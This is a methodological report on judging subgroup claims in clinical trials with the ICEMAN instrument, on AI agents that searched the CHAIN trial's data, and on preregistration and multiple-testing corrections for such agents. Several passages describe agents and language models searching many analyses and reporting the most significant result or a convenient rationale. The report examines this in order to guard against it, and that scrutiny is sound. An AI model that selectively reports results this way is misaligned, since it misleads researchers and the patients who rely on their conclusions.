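*A Consumer's Guide to Subgroup Analyses*, by Oxman and Guyatt (1992), gives seven criteria for judging whether a difference between subgroups is credible. They considered a difference more credible if it was large and statistically significant, if the hypothesis came before the analysis, and if the investigators tested only a few hypotheses. They also considered it more credible if the comparison was between patients in the same study rather than between studies, if other studies showed the same difference, and if indirect evidence, such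 as a biological mechanism, supported it.

Sun, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Is a subgroup effect believable?*, kept these seven criteria and added four. Investigators should define subgroups by something measured before treatment began, and they should predict which subgroup will benefit more. The difference between subgroups should also appear in closely related outcomes and remain after adjustment for other differences between the patients.

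A trial of insulin in intensive care shows why the timing of the measurement matters. Intensive treatment seemed to lower deaths from 52.5% to 43.0% among patients who stayed at least three days, and to raise them from 18.9% to 26.5% among those with shorter stays. But the treatment itself shortened stays. Patients in the comparison group had to be healthier to leave within three days, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable.

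Adjustment matters because patients' characteristics tend to be correlated. In one pooled analysis, aspirin prevented strokes in women but not in men. The men were also younger, so age could explain the difference as well as sex.

Sun, Ioannidis and colleagues later gave clinicians a shorter list of five criteria in *How to Use a Subgroup Analysis*. By 2020, about 30 groups had published lists of between 3 and 21 criteria, and none had first tested its list with users. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) set out to replace these lists with one instrument, ICEMAN. They collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, had a panel of experts rate them, and asked 17 researchers and journal editors to try drafts of the instrument on published claims.

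ICEMAN's version for randomised trials has five questions, including a new one about cut-points. Some older criteria, such as agreement between related outcomes, became optional. Measuring the subgroup variable before treatment became a condition for using the instrument. Biological rationale is no longer a separate criterion and now counts mainly as the reason for a prediction that the investigators made in advance.

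### The five questions

The accompanying manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), gives four possible answers to each question. An effect modifier is a characteristic, such as age, that might change how well a treatment works.

| Question | Definitely lowers credibility | Probably lowers it, or unclear | Probably raises it | Definitely raises it |
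|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | Clearly post hoc, wrong direction, or biologically very implausible | Vague hypothesis or no clear direction | Clear statement of a correct prediction, but no protocol | Correct prediction in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | It points the other way | Little, weak or unclear support | Limited or indirect support | Strong support, such as a significant interaction in a related trial |
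| What is the p-value of the interaction test? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or no test possible | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| How many effect modifiers did they test? | More than about 10, or an explicitly exploratory analysis, with no correction | 4 to 10 with no correction, or no number given | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer with a protocol, or a correction for the number |
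| How did they divide a continuous variable? | At a cut-point chosen from the results | At a cut-point of unclear origin | At a prespecified cut-point | They used the full range |

**Direction.** In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, vasopressin was predicted to help most in severe cases, but it seemed to help most in milder ones. A wrong prediction like this counts heavily against a claim. Naming a subgroup without predicting a direction is hardly better than having no hypothesis, because either result would have fitted. Schandelmaier and colleagues class the old claim that aspirin prevents strokes only in men as one made without a predicted direction.

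**Earlier evidence.** A breast cancer trial suggested that neratinib worked better against tumours with hormone receptors. Three related trials had suggested the reverse and two had found no difference, so the claim gets the lowest rating for earlier evidence. Under the manual, the trials don't all have to agree, since many are too small to show a real difference reliably.

**The interaction test.** Users take the p-value as reported and account for the number of tests the investigators ran in the next question. The star-sign subgroup claim in ISIS-2, with an interaction p-value of about 0.002, would therefore get the best possible answer to this question.

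A subgroup claim is less credible when many possible modifiers were tested. One team tested more than 20 baseline factors in a trial of carotid artery surgery and concluded that the operation helped less in patients on low-dose aspirin. When a later trial randomised patients to low or high doses, those on the low dose did better. The manual also warns that trying several outcomes, time points or statistical methods creates the same problem, even if few modifiers are tested.

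In a trial of everolimus for breast cancer, investigators split patients by a score for chromosome damage. They chose the cut-point, the 75th percentile, by searching for the value that made the difference in treatment effect between the two groups largest. Even so, the interaction test gave p = 0.17.

The user then marks an overall rating on a line with four regions, which correspond roughly to a chance of under 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% and over 75% that the difference is real. The rating depends mostly on the worst answers:

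- If every answer lowers credibility, the rating is very low.
- Two answers of "definitely lowers" usually limit it to low.
- One "definitely lowers", or two "probably lowers", usually limits it to moderate.
- If no answer lowers credibility, the rating is very likely high.

The rule doesn't cover a claim whose only unfavorable answer is one "probably lowers", and its developers call it a suggestion and not an algorithm. If a claim is rated low or very low, doctors should apply the trial's overall result to every subgroup.

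The manual works through a claim from CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid in injured patients with serious bleeding. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to raise them by 44% after three hours (interaction p < 0.0001). The claim is less credible because there was little earlier evidence and because the investigators applied their four planned subgroups to an outcome they had not planned to use. But the time limits came from the protocol, and an analysis of time as a continuous variable showed the same pattern. The manual rates the claim's credibility as moderate. The star-sign claim could be rated no higher than "low", because it fails outright on both prediction and the number of possible groupings.

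### A claim found by AI agents

The CHAIN trial lets us try ICEMAN on a claim from an AI search. It tested FYTF-919, a traditional Chinese herbal medicine, in 1,648 patients with bleeding in the brain. The main outcome was a score based on the modified Rankin Scale, which grades patients from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). After 90 days the average score was 0.44 in both groups, with a difference of 0.01 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Chinese Herbal Medicine in Patients With Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2024). The subgroups the investigators tested didn't differ either.

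In 2026 Zhang, Cai and Tan reported a new search of the trial's data by EMAC, a system of AI agents. One agent screened 89 baseline variables for clinical validity. A second generated rules that defined subgroups. A third scored each rule by the size of the treatment effect, its statistical significance, the number of patients, and how clinically plausible a language model judged the rule to be. The second agent then used these scores to revise the rules over repeated rounds.

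The search covered 1,642 patients and found significant differences between patient profiles in all five comparisons involving the drug and surgery. The largest adjusted odds ratio was 4.55, for surgery compared with no surgery among patients on the drug. Comparisons of the drug's own benefit gave 2.80. Haematoma volume, the amount of blood that had collected in the brain, appeared repeatedly in the rules. Zhang and colleagues call the work exploratory and propose it as a source of hypotheses for future trials.

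EMAC used patients' condition after 180 days, which was not the trial's main outcome, and counted grades 0 to 2 as a good result. Guo, Chen and Wu (2024) include the original analysis plan in the trial's *Supplementary appendix*, dated January 2024, three months before the trial's leaders learned which patients had received the drug. The plan made the 180-day score a secondary outcome, counted grades 0 to 3 as a good result, and ruled out subgroup analyses of that two-way split. A cut between grades 2 and 3 is accepted in stroke research, but here it was another choice made after the trial had come out neutral, and it moved everyone with moderate disability from the good group to the poor one.

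The comparison with the largest effect has a worse problem. CHAIN randomised patients to the drug or a placebo, and its plan lists surgery only among the other treatments that patients might receive. Surgeons presumably decided whom to operate on, so patients who had surgery probably differed from the rest in ways that affect recovery. They also had to live long enough to have the operation. The analysis plan for another trial, *Update on the Surgical Trial in Lobar Intracerebral Haemorrhage (STICH II)*, states that any analysis by the treatment its patients actually received "will be biased and extremely difficult to interpret". The odds ratio of 4.55 might mostly reflect which patients the surgeons chose.

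To validate the top-ranked subgroups, Zhang and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for other variables. They mention no separate group of patients, so they seem to have used the same patients as in the search. A regression can show that a difference isn't due to some other measured characteristic, but it can't rule out chance, because a chance pattern in these patients will still be there when someone analyses them again.

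A search through many rules can easily produce significant results in all five comparisons by chance. If there were no real differences and the agents tried the equivalent of 100 independent rules in each comparison, all five would yield at least one p-value below 0.05 about 97% of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. The agents also favoured rules with small p-values, so we would expect the top-ranked rules to have small p-values even without real differences. Correcting for the number of rules would help. Zhang and colleagues describe their p-values as adjusted, but do not say whether they adjusted for the number of rules or for the patients' characteristics.

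### A second search of the same trial

Zhong, Wang and Zeng searched the CHAIN data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. They used the planned 90-day outcome, available for 1,619 patients, and then ran conventional interaction tests.

The effect seemed to depend on haematoma volume (p = 0.008). Patients with haematomas of 16 to 56 mL scored 0.07 higher with the drug (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.11), and those with smaller or larger haematomas showed no benefit. The drug also seemed to work better in patients who entered the trial at least 15 hours after the bleed (p = 0.029).

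On what the two teams report, the ICEMAN answers would be roughly these:

| Question | EMAC: profiles that benefit from the drug | Causal forest: haematoma of 16–56 mL | Causal forest: entry after 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers or unclear | Probably lowers or unclear |
| Earlier evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Interaction test | Unclear | Probably raises | Probably lowers |
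| Number tested | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers or unclear | Probably lowers or unclear |
| Cut-points | Definitely lowers if the agents chose them | Full range for the test, but apparently not for the limits | Probably lowers or unclear |
| Highest likely rating | Very low | Moderate | Very low |

The haematoma result from the causal forest is the best of the three, because the team tested volume as a continuous variable. Even so, rating its credibility "moderate" seems generous. The overall difference in the trial was only 0.01, so if more than about a seventh of the patients had haematomas between 16 and 56 mL, the others must have done slightly worse on the drug than on the placebo. If half did, the others did about 0.05 worse on average. Anyone who believes in the benefit therefore has to consider that the drug may have harmed other patients, or accept that chance has exaggerated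 the benefit.

The 15-hour cutoff is also odd, because the original plan adjusted for time by dividing patients at 12 hours, and STICH II planned to divide its patients at 21. It also isn't obvious why a drug meant to limit bleeding should work better when patients get it later. Age was among the three strongest contributors in the forest, but Zhong and colleagues found no difference by age when they tested for one, so a high ranking in the forest is weak evidence on its own.

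Both searches picked out haematoma volume, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they analysed nearly the same patients. If the drug looked good by chance in patients with a certain amount of bleeding, both methods would tend to find that pattern.

*How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* (Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues, 2025) describes a different procedure, for the Japanese Lung Cancer Society, that in principle rejects any subgroup finding from a trial whose main result wasn't positive. Every claim from CHAIN would fail under that rule. The rule removes the temptation to rescue a failed trial, but it would also reject a real finding about a drug that helps some patients and harms others. The procedure is much more lenient than ICEMAN about p-values. An interaction p-value below 0.05 counts as certain enough and one below 0.15 as plausible,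 while under ICEMAN chance is a very likely explanation for anything above 0.05. In a trial with a positive main result, an interaction with p = 0.029 would get the top grade under the Society's procedure and the second-lowest under ICEMAN.

### What an AI search does to the criteria

Plausibility suffers most, because a language model can quickly write an explanation, with references, for whichever subgroup appears to benefit. Before the CHAIN trial began, its registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chinese Herbal Medicine in Acute INtracerebral Haemorrhage (CHAIN) Trial*, cited earlier research suggesting that FYTF-919 reduces haematoma and bleeding. That makes haematoma volume a sensible variable to look at, but it doesn't show which patients should benefit. If the drug had worked best in large haematomas, one could say that they had the most blood to clear. If it had worked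 best in small ones, one could say that it stopped them growing in time. For medium ones, the explanation is that small haematomas heal anyway and large ones are beyond help.

A plausible rationale is weaker evidence for a subgroup claim when false claims often have one too. Burke, Sussman and colleagues (2015), in *Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses*, estimate that the average published subgroup analysis has at most about a 5% chance of examining a real difference. If experts would call 80% of real differences plausible but only 20% of false ones, their judgment that a difference is plausible would raise the chance that it is real from 5% to about 17%. If a model can produce a convincing rationale for 95% of real differences and 90% of false ones, such a rationale raises the chance only to 5.3%.

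These percentages for experts and models are invented, and apparently no one has published a test of how well language models tell real subgroup effects from false ones. The models that rated research ideas for Bao and colleagues give some reason for pessimism, since they placed nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale. One simple check is to show a model each claim together with its reverse, without saying which one the data supported. If the model finds both plausible, its score is not evidence for either.

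People also explain results after seeing them. The ICEMAN manual cautions against trusting such explanations because investigators have probably considered several and kept the one that fitted. But an expert asked to defend a silly subgroup may eventually get embarrassed and refuse. EMAC adds a further problem because it uses plausibility to choose its rules, so the rules it selects will tend to sound reasonable. A reader who then gives the winning rule extra credit for sounding reasonable is counting the same judgement twice.

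A model's judgement could still be useful if it were made without access to any outcomes. The model could rank the 89 variables and predict the direction of each difference, and the data could then prove those predictions wrong. The predictions could also be used to answer the first ICEMAN question.

The question about the number of modifiers has a different weakness, which is that nobody can answer it without a count. Zhang and colleagues report 89 variables, enough to define thousands of subgroups, but not the number of rules. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned survey of cancer trials that would treat missing information as a reason for lower credibility. The same policy makes sense for AI searches. It would also encourage people to publish the search log, which an agent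 can keep more easily than a human team.

ICEMAN's scale doesn't go high enough for searches this large, even if every test is counted. A search of 11 modifiers gets the same answer as a search of 11,000 rules. Any interaction with a p-value of 0.005 or less gets full marks, but 89 independent tests of differences that don't exist have a 36% chance of producing at least one such p-value, and 1,000 tests have a chance of over 99%. The thresholds suit a human team that looked at perhaps a dozen subgroups, but a p-value of 0.005 might be unremarkable for an agent that tests many more.

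The choice of cut-points multiplies the number of possible subgroups in the same way. With 20 possible limits for haematoma volume, there are 190 ranges like "16 to 56 mL", far more than a human analyst would have the patience to test.

Evidence from earlier trials is more reliable, because an agent can't change what those trials found. The agent can still cite them selectively, but a reader can check the references.

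### How far to trust the ratings

ICEMAN is based on expert consensus. Its developers identified 40 experts and invited 18, and nine joined them on the panel. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that the panel argued about them, particularly those for p-values. They also warn that the five questions may omit considerations important to algorithms that discover subgroups from data, though they doubt that more complex analysis could make a claim credible if it already rates low.

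The 17 test users showed that people could understand ICEMAN, but when it appeared, its developers had not tested whether users would agree with one another or rate claims correctly. In their survey of cancer trials, two people rate each claim separately and then settle their differences, because different investigators may reach different conclusions. Agreeing on a final rating is sensible, but it doesn't show readers how far to trust a rating made by one person.

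It is harder to tell whether claims with high ratings replicate more often. In 2010, Sun and colleagues suggested that someone test the criteria on subgroup effects already known to be real or spurious. Ten years later, the ICEMAN team doubted there would ever be enough replication attempts to do this, and invited users to send in their ratings for a database. Evidence on this question, and on agreement between raters, remains hard to find, so the bands of 25%, 50% and 75% are informed guesses.

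The guesses look reasonable, at least for ordinary claims. Burke and colleagues put the power of most subgroup tests at 20% to 30%. With 25% power and a 5% prior chance that the difference exists, a significant interaction would be real about 21% of the time, within ICEMAN's lowest band. Burke and colleagues argue that investigators should treat a subgroup analysis as a real test only if they would have given the difference at least a 20% chance of existing before the analysis, and preferably more than 50%.

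Credibility ratings of individual claims can be wrong in either direction. The amlodipine finding had a planned subgroup and a significant interaction, so it would have done well on some of the questions, but it failed in the next trial. Burke and colleagues describe the opposite case, from a trial called BARI. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with diabetes did better with coronary bypass surgery than with catheter procedures. There had been little reason to expect this, and it would probably have scored poorly on ICEMAN, but later evidence mostly supports it.

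Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence about the checklist by running AI searches on simulated trials, where they know which differences are real. If raters who didn't know the answers rated the real differences no higher than the false ones, that would be a good reason to stop using ICEMAN on claims of this kind. This would test only four of the five questions, because the other is about earlier trials, which simulated patients don't have.

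## Can the analysis be fixed in advance when an AI does the searching?

Investigators get credit on three of ICEMAN's five questions for what they wrote down before they saw the results. Clinical trials have an established routine for this, but it is less clear what a plan should contain when an agent decides what to test as it goes.

### How trials fix their analyses

A drug trial normally leaves three dated records. The first is a public registration, which lists the main outcomes and should appear before the first patient enrols. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required registration before they consider a trial for publication. The second is the protocol, which describes the whole trial and the main features of the analysis. The third is the statistical analysis plan, which adds technical detail such as how to handle missing values.

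The rules for the analysis plan come from ICH E9, an international guideline that the FDA publishes. Statisticians may revise the plan after the data are in, as long as they don't know which patients received which treatment. For instance, they might notice some implausible blood pressures and decide how to handle them without knowing which choice favours the drug. They must finish the plan before anyone reveals the treatments, and record when each happened. Only analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory. A plan may allow the statistical model to change in response to early results, provided it explains how.

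Under ICH E9, most subgroup analyses are exploratory, and regulators are unlikely to accept a conclusion based on them alone. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) asks companies to separate the exploratory subgroups from a few key ones, where they have some reason to expect a different effect. Listing a characteristic does not count as prespecifying an interest in it. If a trial fails overall and the company wants to sell the drug for use in a subgroup, the agency usually expects another trial.

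The agency is less strict about advance planning when a result is unfavorable. A company can't dismiss a poor result in a subgroup just because nobody planned to look there. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to plan as few subgroup analyses as possible.

### What a plan secures

A plan that names one test removes the selection problem described at the start of this report. The chosen analysis Q no longer depends on the data, so Pr(p ≤ α | Q = q) equals Pr(p ≤ α), which is at most α for a valid test. If the plan names several tests, readers know how many there were, which they need to correct for multiplicity. If it also gives the predicted direction of each effect, the analyst can't count a result in either direction as a success.

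Many plans are too vague to fix the analysis in advance. *Evaluation of Planned Subgroup Analysis in Protocols of Randomized Clinical Trials* (Taji Heravi, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2021) examined 292 protocols that ethics committees approved in 2016. Of the 96 that included subgroup analyses, only 16 stated a hypothesis, 14 gave the expected direction of the subgroup effect, and 26 specified an interaction test. In 43 of the 96, it was unclear how many subgroup analyses the investigators intended to run. Some investigators may have added these details in later analysis plans, which Taji Heravi and colleagues did not have.

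A precise plan doesn't make the hypothesis a good one, as the amlodipine trials showed, and it doesn't remove bias. If the CHAIN investigators had planned years ahead to compare patients who had surgery with those who didn't, the comparison would still have been biased because the surgeons chose whom to operate on.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles that compared plans with published papers, nearly all in medicine. Between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. The articles varied so much that a new survey might find a primary discrepancy in anywhere from 10% to 68% of studies. These figures include changes that the researchers disclosed, which are much less worrying.

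The changes are often small enough to overlook. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a survey of gastroenterology journals, found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials, most commonly in the timing of the outcome measurement. The EMAC search of the CHAIN data made the same kind of change when it used results at 180 days instead of 90.

Reports of subgroup plans are no more reliable. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes a study by Kasenda and colleagues in which 132 of 515 trials reported subgroup analyses that their protocols didn't mention. About a third of published statements that a subgroup was prespecified had no support in the protocol. A reader who gives an ICEMAN point for prespecification based only on the published report will therefore often be wrong.

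Psychologists took up preregistration more recently, and at first they often departed from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that a leading journal had given a preregistration badge. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none.

One reason is that few people compare a paper with its preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports that, in a study of 201 preregistered articles with open peer review, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. Checking an agent's work would take much less effort, because a program can compare the code that ran with the code in the plan. The check should use the code itself rather than the agent's account of it, since most of the papers that Lee and colleagues tested did not match their own code.

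### What could be fixed for an agent

The minimum would be to fix the hypothesis in advance, but this leaves the agent a great deal of freedom. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents with the same data and hypothesis reached different conclusions, depending partly on their persona.

A stronger option is to fix the final test. The agent explores freely, then writes down one hypothesis and the exact code to test it, and someone else runs that code once on data the agent has never seen. The number of analyses the agent tried beforehand doesn't matter, because chance patterns in the new data could not have influenced any of them. The drawback is that somebody must collect new data or hold some back from the start.

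The third option is to fix the whole search procedure, including its budget and stopping rule. The stopping rule matters because an agent that is allowed to continue until something is significant needs only 20 independent tests, on average, to get its first false positive. Agents also give different answers on different runs, so the plan has to state how many runs there will be and how to combine them, or the user can keep the run with the best result.

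A procedure fixed in advance can still give invalid p-values. For example, "Run 1,000 tests and report the smallest p-value" is a definite plan, but it would nearly always produce a false positive. Fixing the procedure does make a test on shuffled data more useful, because the error rate measured in that test would be a poor guide to the real analysis if someone later rewrote the prompt.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies whose subjects are AI agents, but most of it would also suit an agent that analyses data. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings that control randomness, and the limits on tokens and retries. They record the date of access too, because a company can change a model without changing its name. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. If someone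 picked a prompt from fifteen because it gave the expected result, the analysis is already selected, even if nobody changes the prompt afterwards.

The files also need protection from later edits. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) recorded a hash of every script, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and its analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. The researchers froze the plan on 26 October 2026, but the only record of the time is in their own private repository, as they acknowledge. A reader with a copy can check that it is the frozen plan, but has to trust the researchers about when they froze it. A public registry would solve this with almost no extra effort.

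*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses studies that use a language model to label data, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels give the desired answer. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher registers the prompt and analysis, then runs them on the next suitable model that any of several companies releases. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when the prompt is registered. The average wait would have been about two weeks.

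They tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with no real effect. When a combination gave a false effect on one model, it did not give one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In their own preregistered test, it failed in six of seven cases. In the second task, a false effect meant that the model picked the second of two days as lower in calories at least 53% of the time, when the true figure was about 50%. Of the 184 usable combinations, 44 (24%) reached that threshold, and 12 of those 44 (27%) still reached it on the next model. So choosing a combination that had already given a false effect gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what preregistration is meant to ensure. But 27% is still a high rate of false effects. The 53% threshold was low, since a test at the 5% level with 100 pairs of days would have required 59%.

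### Lock Before Reveal

The options so far make the agent stop learning from the data before the real test begins. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule, called Lock Before Reveal, that lets the agent keep learning in one important case, the randomised experiment.

Suppose an online shop shows a new page to a random half of its customers and measures how much everyone spends. The shop has a fixed question, which is how the page affects average spending. But customers differ widely in how much they normally spend, and this noise can hide a small effect. An analyst who can predict each customer's spending from their history, such as their orders in the previous 90 days, can remove much of the noise. An AI agent is useful here because it can search many possible predictors, but this is also dangerous because each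 set of predictors gives a slightly different p-value and the agent can pick the lowest.

Under Lock Before Reveal, the data arrive in batches, and each batch goes through four steps.

1. **Propose.** The language model suggests up to four new programs, each of which calculates something from the customers' histories before the experiment.
2. **Lock.** The system fits its prediction models to data from earlier batches, then freezes the programs and the models.
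3. **Reveal.** The system uncovers the new batch's treatments and outcomes. The frozen models already in use give each customer a score, which nobody can revise later.
4. **Reward.** The system checks whether each new program would have improved the predictions for this batch. Those that did so join the pool of programs used for the next batch.

Then the cycle repeats. The first batch has no new proposals and relies on one program that the model wrote from a description of the database, with prediction models fitted to data from before the experiment. The reward is

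R = 1 − (prediction error with the new program) / (prediction error without it),

and a program joins the pool if R is above zero. The estimated treatment effect is the average of all the customers' scores. Every batch therefore serves twice, first as evidence and then as feedback, but the feedback can influence only later batches.

### Why the estimate stays unbiased

For each customer, let m₁ be the predicted spending with the new page and m₀ the predicted spending with the old one. Let Y be what the customer actually spent, A be 1 for the new page and 0 for the old, and e be the probability of getting the new page. The score is

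m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e).

The first part is the predicted effect. The rest corrects it by how wrong the prediction was for the page the customer saw. Suppose a customer would spend 10 with the new page and 4 with the old one, so the true effect is 6, and has a 50% chance of getting either page.

| Predicted spending (new page, old page) | Score if they get the new page | Score if they get the old page | Average |
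|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 9, 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 10, 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first two predictions wrongly put the effect at 2, but the score still averages 6. The average is the same for any prediction, so a bad proposal from the language model can't bias the result. Better predictions reduce the spread, as the last row shows, which narrows the confidence interval.

It stops working if the agent can choose the prediction after seeing which page the customer got. The agent could then use the first row for customers who got the new page and the second for those who got the old one, and the score would be 8 every time. Locking the models before the agent sees which page each customer got prevents this.

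### The test with no true effect

He and colleagues tested the rule on experiments built from real databases, with randomly assigned treatments that had no effect on anyone. They gave eleven language models 240 such experiments each and told them that the product team believed the treatment worked. The models had ten rounds, and in this test they saw the estimate and p-value of every program they tried.

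When the models searched the complete data and chose which analysis to report, 11.1% of the experiments gave a false positive. The rate was 6.8% under the Lock Before Reveal rule, and 7.5% when there was no search and only each model's first program was used. The programs themselves did not account for the improvement. When He and colleagues ran the programs proposed under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

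The rule therefore removed the errors that came from searching, but neither of the lower rates is 5%. The gap may be due to chance. If all eleven models worked on the same 240 random assignments, the pooled figures are much less precise than figures from 2,640 independent experiments would be, and 7.5% is within the range expected from a valid test. A larger check supports this explanation. Across 2,000 new random assignments, about 95% of the intervals under the rule contained the true effect, as they should, compared with about 92% when the researchers deliberately picked the worst of ten analyses.

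Searching also did only modest damage to begin with, because the analyses all estimated the same effect in the same people and so tended to agree. An agent that can also change the outcome or the subgroup has far more room to go wrong, and He and colleagues did not test such an agent.

In experiments with a real effect, the rule also made confidence intervals about 15% narrower on average than with no adjustment, roughly the same improvement as having 40% more participants.

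However, the rule works only if someone assigned the treatment at random, with known probabilities. A health survey like NHANES doesn't qualify, because nobody randomised people's vitamin C. The data must also arrive in batches that the agent can't see early, although a gatekeeper can create these by hiding parts of an existing dataset, as He and colleagues did. The predictors must come from before the treatment. Finally, the rule covers only a single average effect. If an agent looked at women in one batch and smokers in the next, the final average would mix the effect in women with the effect in smokers.

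### Registering everything

An agent can write thousands of hypotheses in an afternoon, so it could register all of them and later point to whichever came true. It could even register "the drug helps women more" and "the drug helps men more" in separate documents.

Registering a large number of hypotheses does little harm if they are all in one document. Testing the 15,842 subgroups from the earlier example would still give about 790 significant results for a useless drug, but readers of the registration would know the number of tests and could correct for it. The European Medicines Agency's rule about lists also helps, because an agent that registers every hypothesis has not singled out any of them. Readers could reasonably treat the whole list as exploratory unless the plan picks out a few main hypotheses.

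Separate registrations are a more serious problem, because each one looks like a careful prediction. Registries would have to make it easy to find every plan for the same dataset, and users would have to declare all their plans. That is hard to enforce when anyone can analyse the dataset without permission.

### When the model has already read the results

Thomas and colleagues point out that preregistration protects a study only because the data don't exist yet when the researcher commits to a plan. AI agents often work on public datasets that are years old, and the language model's training data may have included papers about them. If someone asks the model to predict which factors are associated with depression in NHANES, its training data probably included some of the 28 published links. A correct prediction might then repeat a finding from the same data, in which case testing it on those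 data would provide no new evidence.

This weakens the earlier suggestion that a model could rank the 89 variables in the CHAIN trial before seeing any outcomes. The trial's main results came out in 2024, so a more recent model may know them. Human experts have the same problem, but researchers can ask them what they have read. A model can't reliably report what was in its training data, and a result it can't recite may still influence its guesses. It is unclear how often this happens, and there seems to be little direct measurement of it for published research findings.

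The safest remedy is to test the hypothesis on unpublished data or on data collected after the model's training ended. Hiding the variable names would also make it harder for the model to recall the data, but it would keep the model from using the background knowledge that makes its hypotheses better than random ones. Waiting for the next model, as Thomas and colleagues propose, stops people from tuning prompts but could make this problem worse, because a newer model's training data is more likely to include information about old data.

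New randomisation gives better protection. The proof behind Lock Before Reveal holds even if every customer's spending under both pages is known in advance, because it relies only on the assignment being unpredictable. A model that had memorised the whole database still couldn't bias the estimate if the researchers randomly assigned the treatments afterwards. This doesn't help with a published trial, where the treatments have already been assigned and the results recorded.

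### Room for discovery

The other common complaint is that strict plans limit discovery. Much of an agent's value comes from noticing things nobody thought to ask about, and some unplanned findings are real, such as the advantage of bypass surgery for people with diabetes in the BARI trial.

Preregistration allows all of this. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* calls it a misconception that researchers are bound by their plans. Departing from a plan can improve a study, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test, but the researchers need to disclose the change so that readers can take it into account when judging the result. An agent can explore without limit if it labels its findings as exploratory.

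A finding labeled "exploratory" still needs someone to pay for a second study before anyone should act on it, and most subgroup claims in medicine never got one. An agent that produces hundreds of exploratory findings a week makes the shortage of follow-up studies worse. Lock Before Reveal avoids part of this expense because its agent keeps learning during the experiment. On one retailer's sales data, the agent's prediction error had fallen by 49% by the tenth round. But the agent learns only how to measure an effect that people had already decided to study.

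## Which statistical corrections hold up when the search adapts to the data?

An agent that chooses what to study will run many tests, and someone then has to decide which of its significant results to keep. Statisticians have for decades had corrections for this problem that work well on a fixed list of tests, but an agent seldom works from such a list.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an agent tests all ten hypotheses listed in a plan and gets the p-values below. Six are under 0.05. Each correction compares the sorted p-values with its own thresholds.

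| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
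| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Findings kept** | | **2** | **2** | **6** |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value has to be 0.005 or less. This limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive among all the tests, to 5%. The limit holds whether or not the tests are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the ten individual 0.5% chances.

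Holm's method controls the same error but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. The threshold can rise because, until the first false positive, every finding already accepted is real, so the correction only has to cover the rest. Here the third p-value is too large, so Holm also keeps two findings. A third p-value of 0.006 would have passed Holm's threshold of 0.00625 but not Bonferroni's of 0.005.

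The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. If none of the ten effects existed, an average of 0.3 p-values would fall below a cut-off of 0.03 by chance. Six do, and 0.3 is 5% of six, so the method keeps all six. A cut-off of 0.2 would give seven findings, but chance alone could account for two of them, or 29%.

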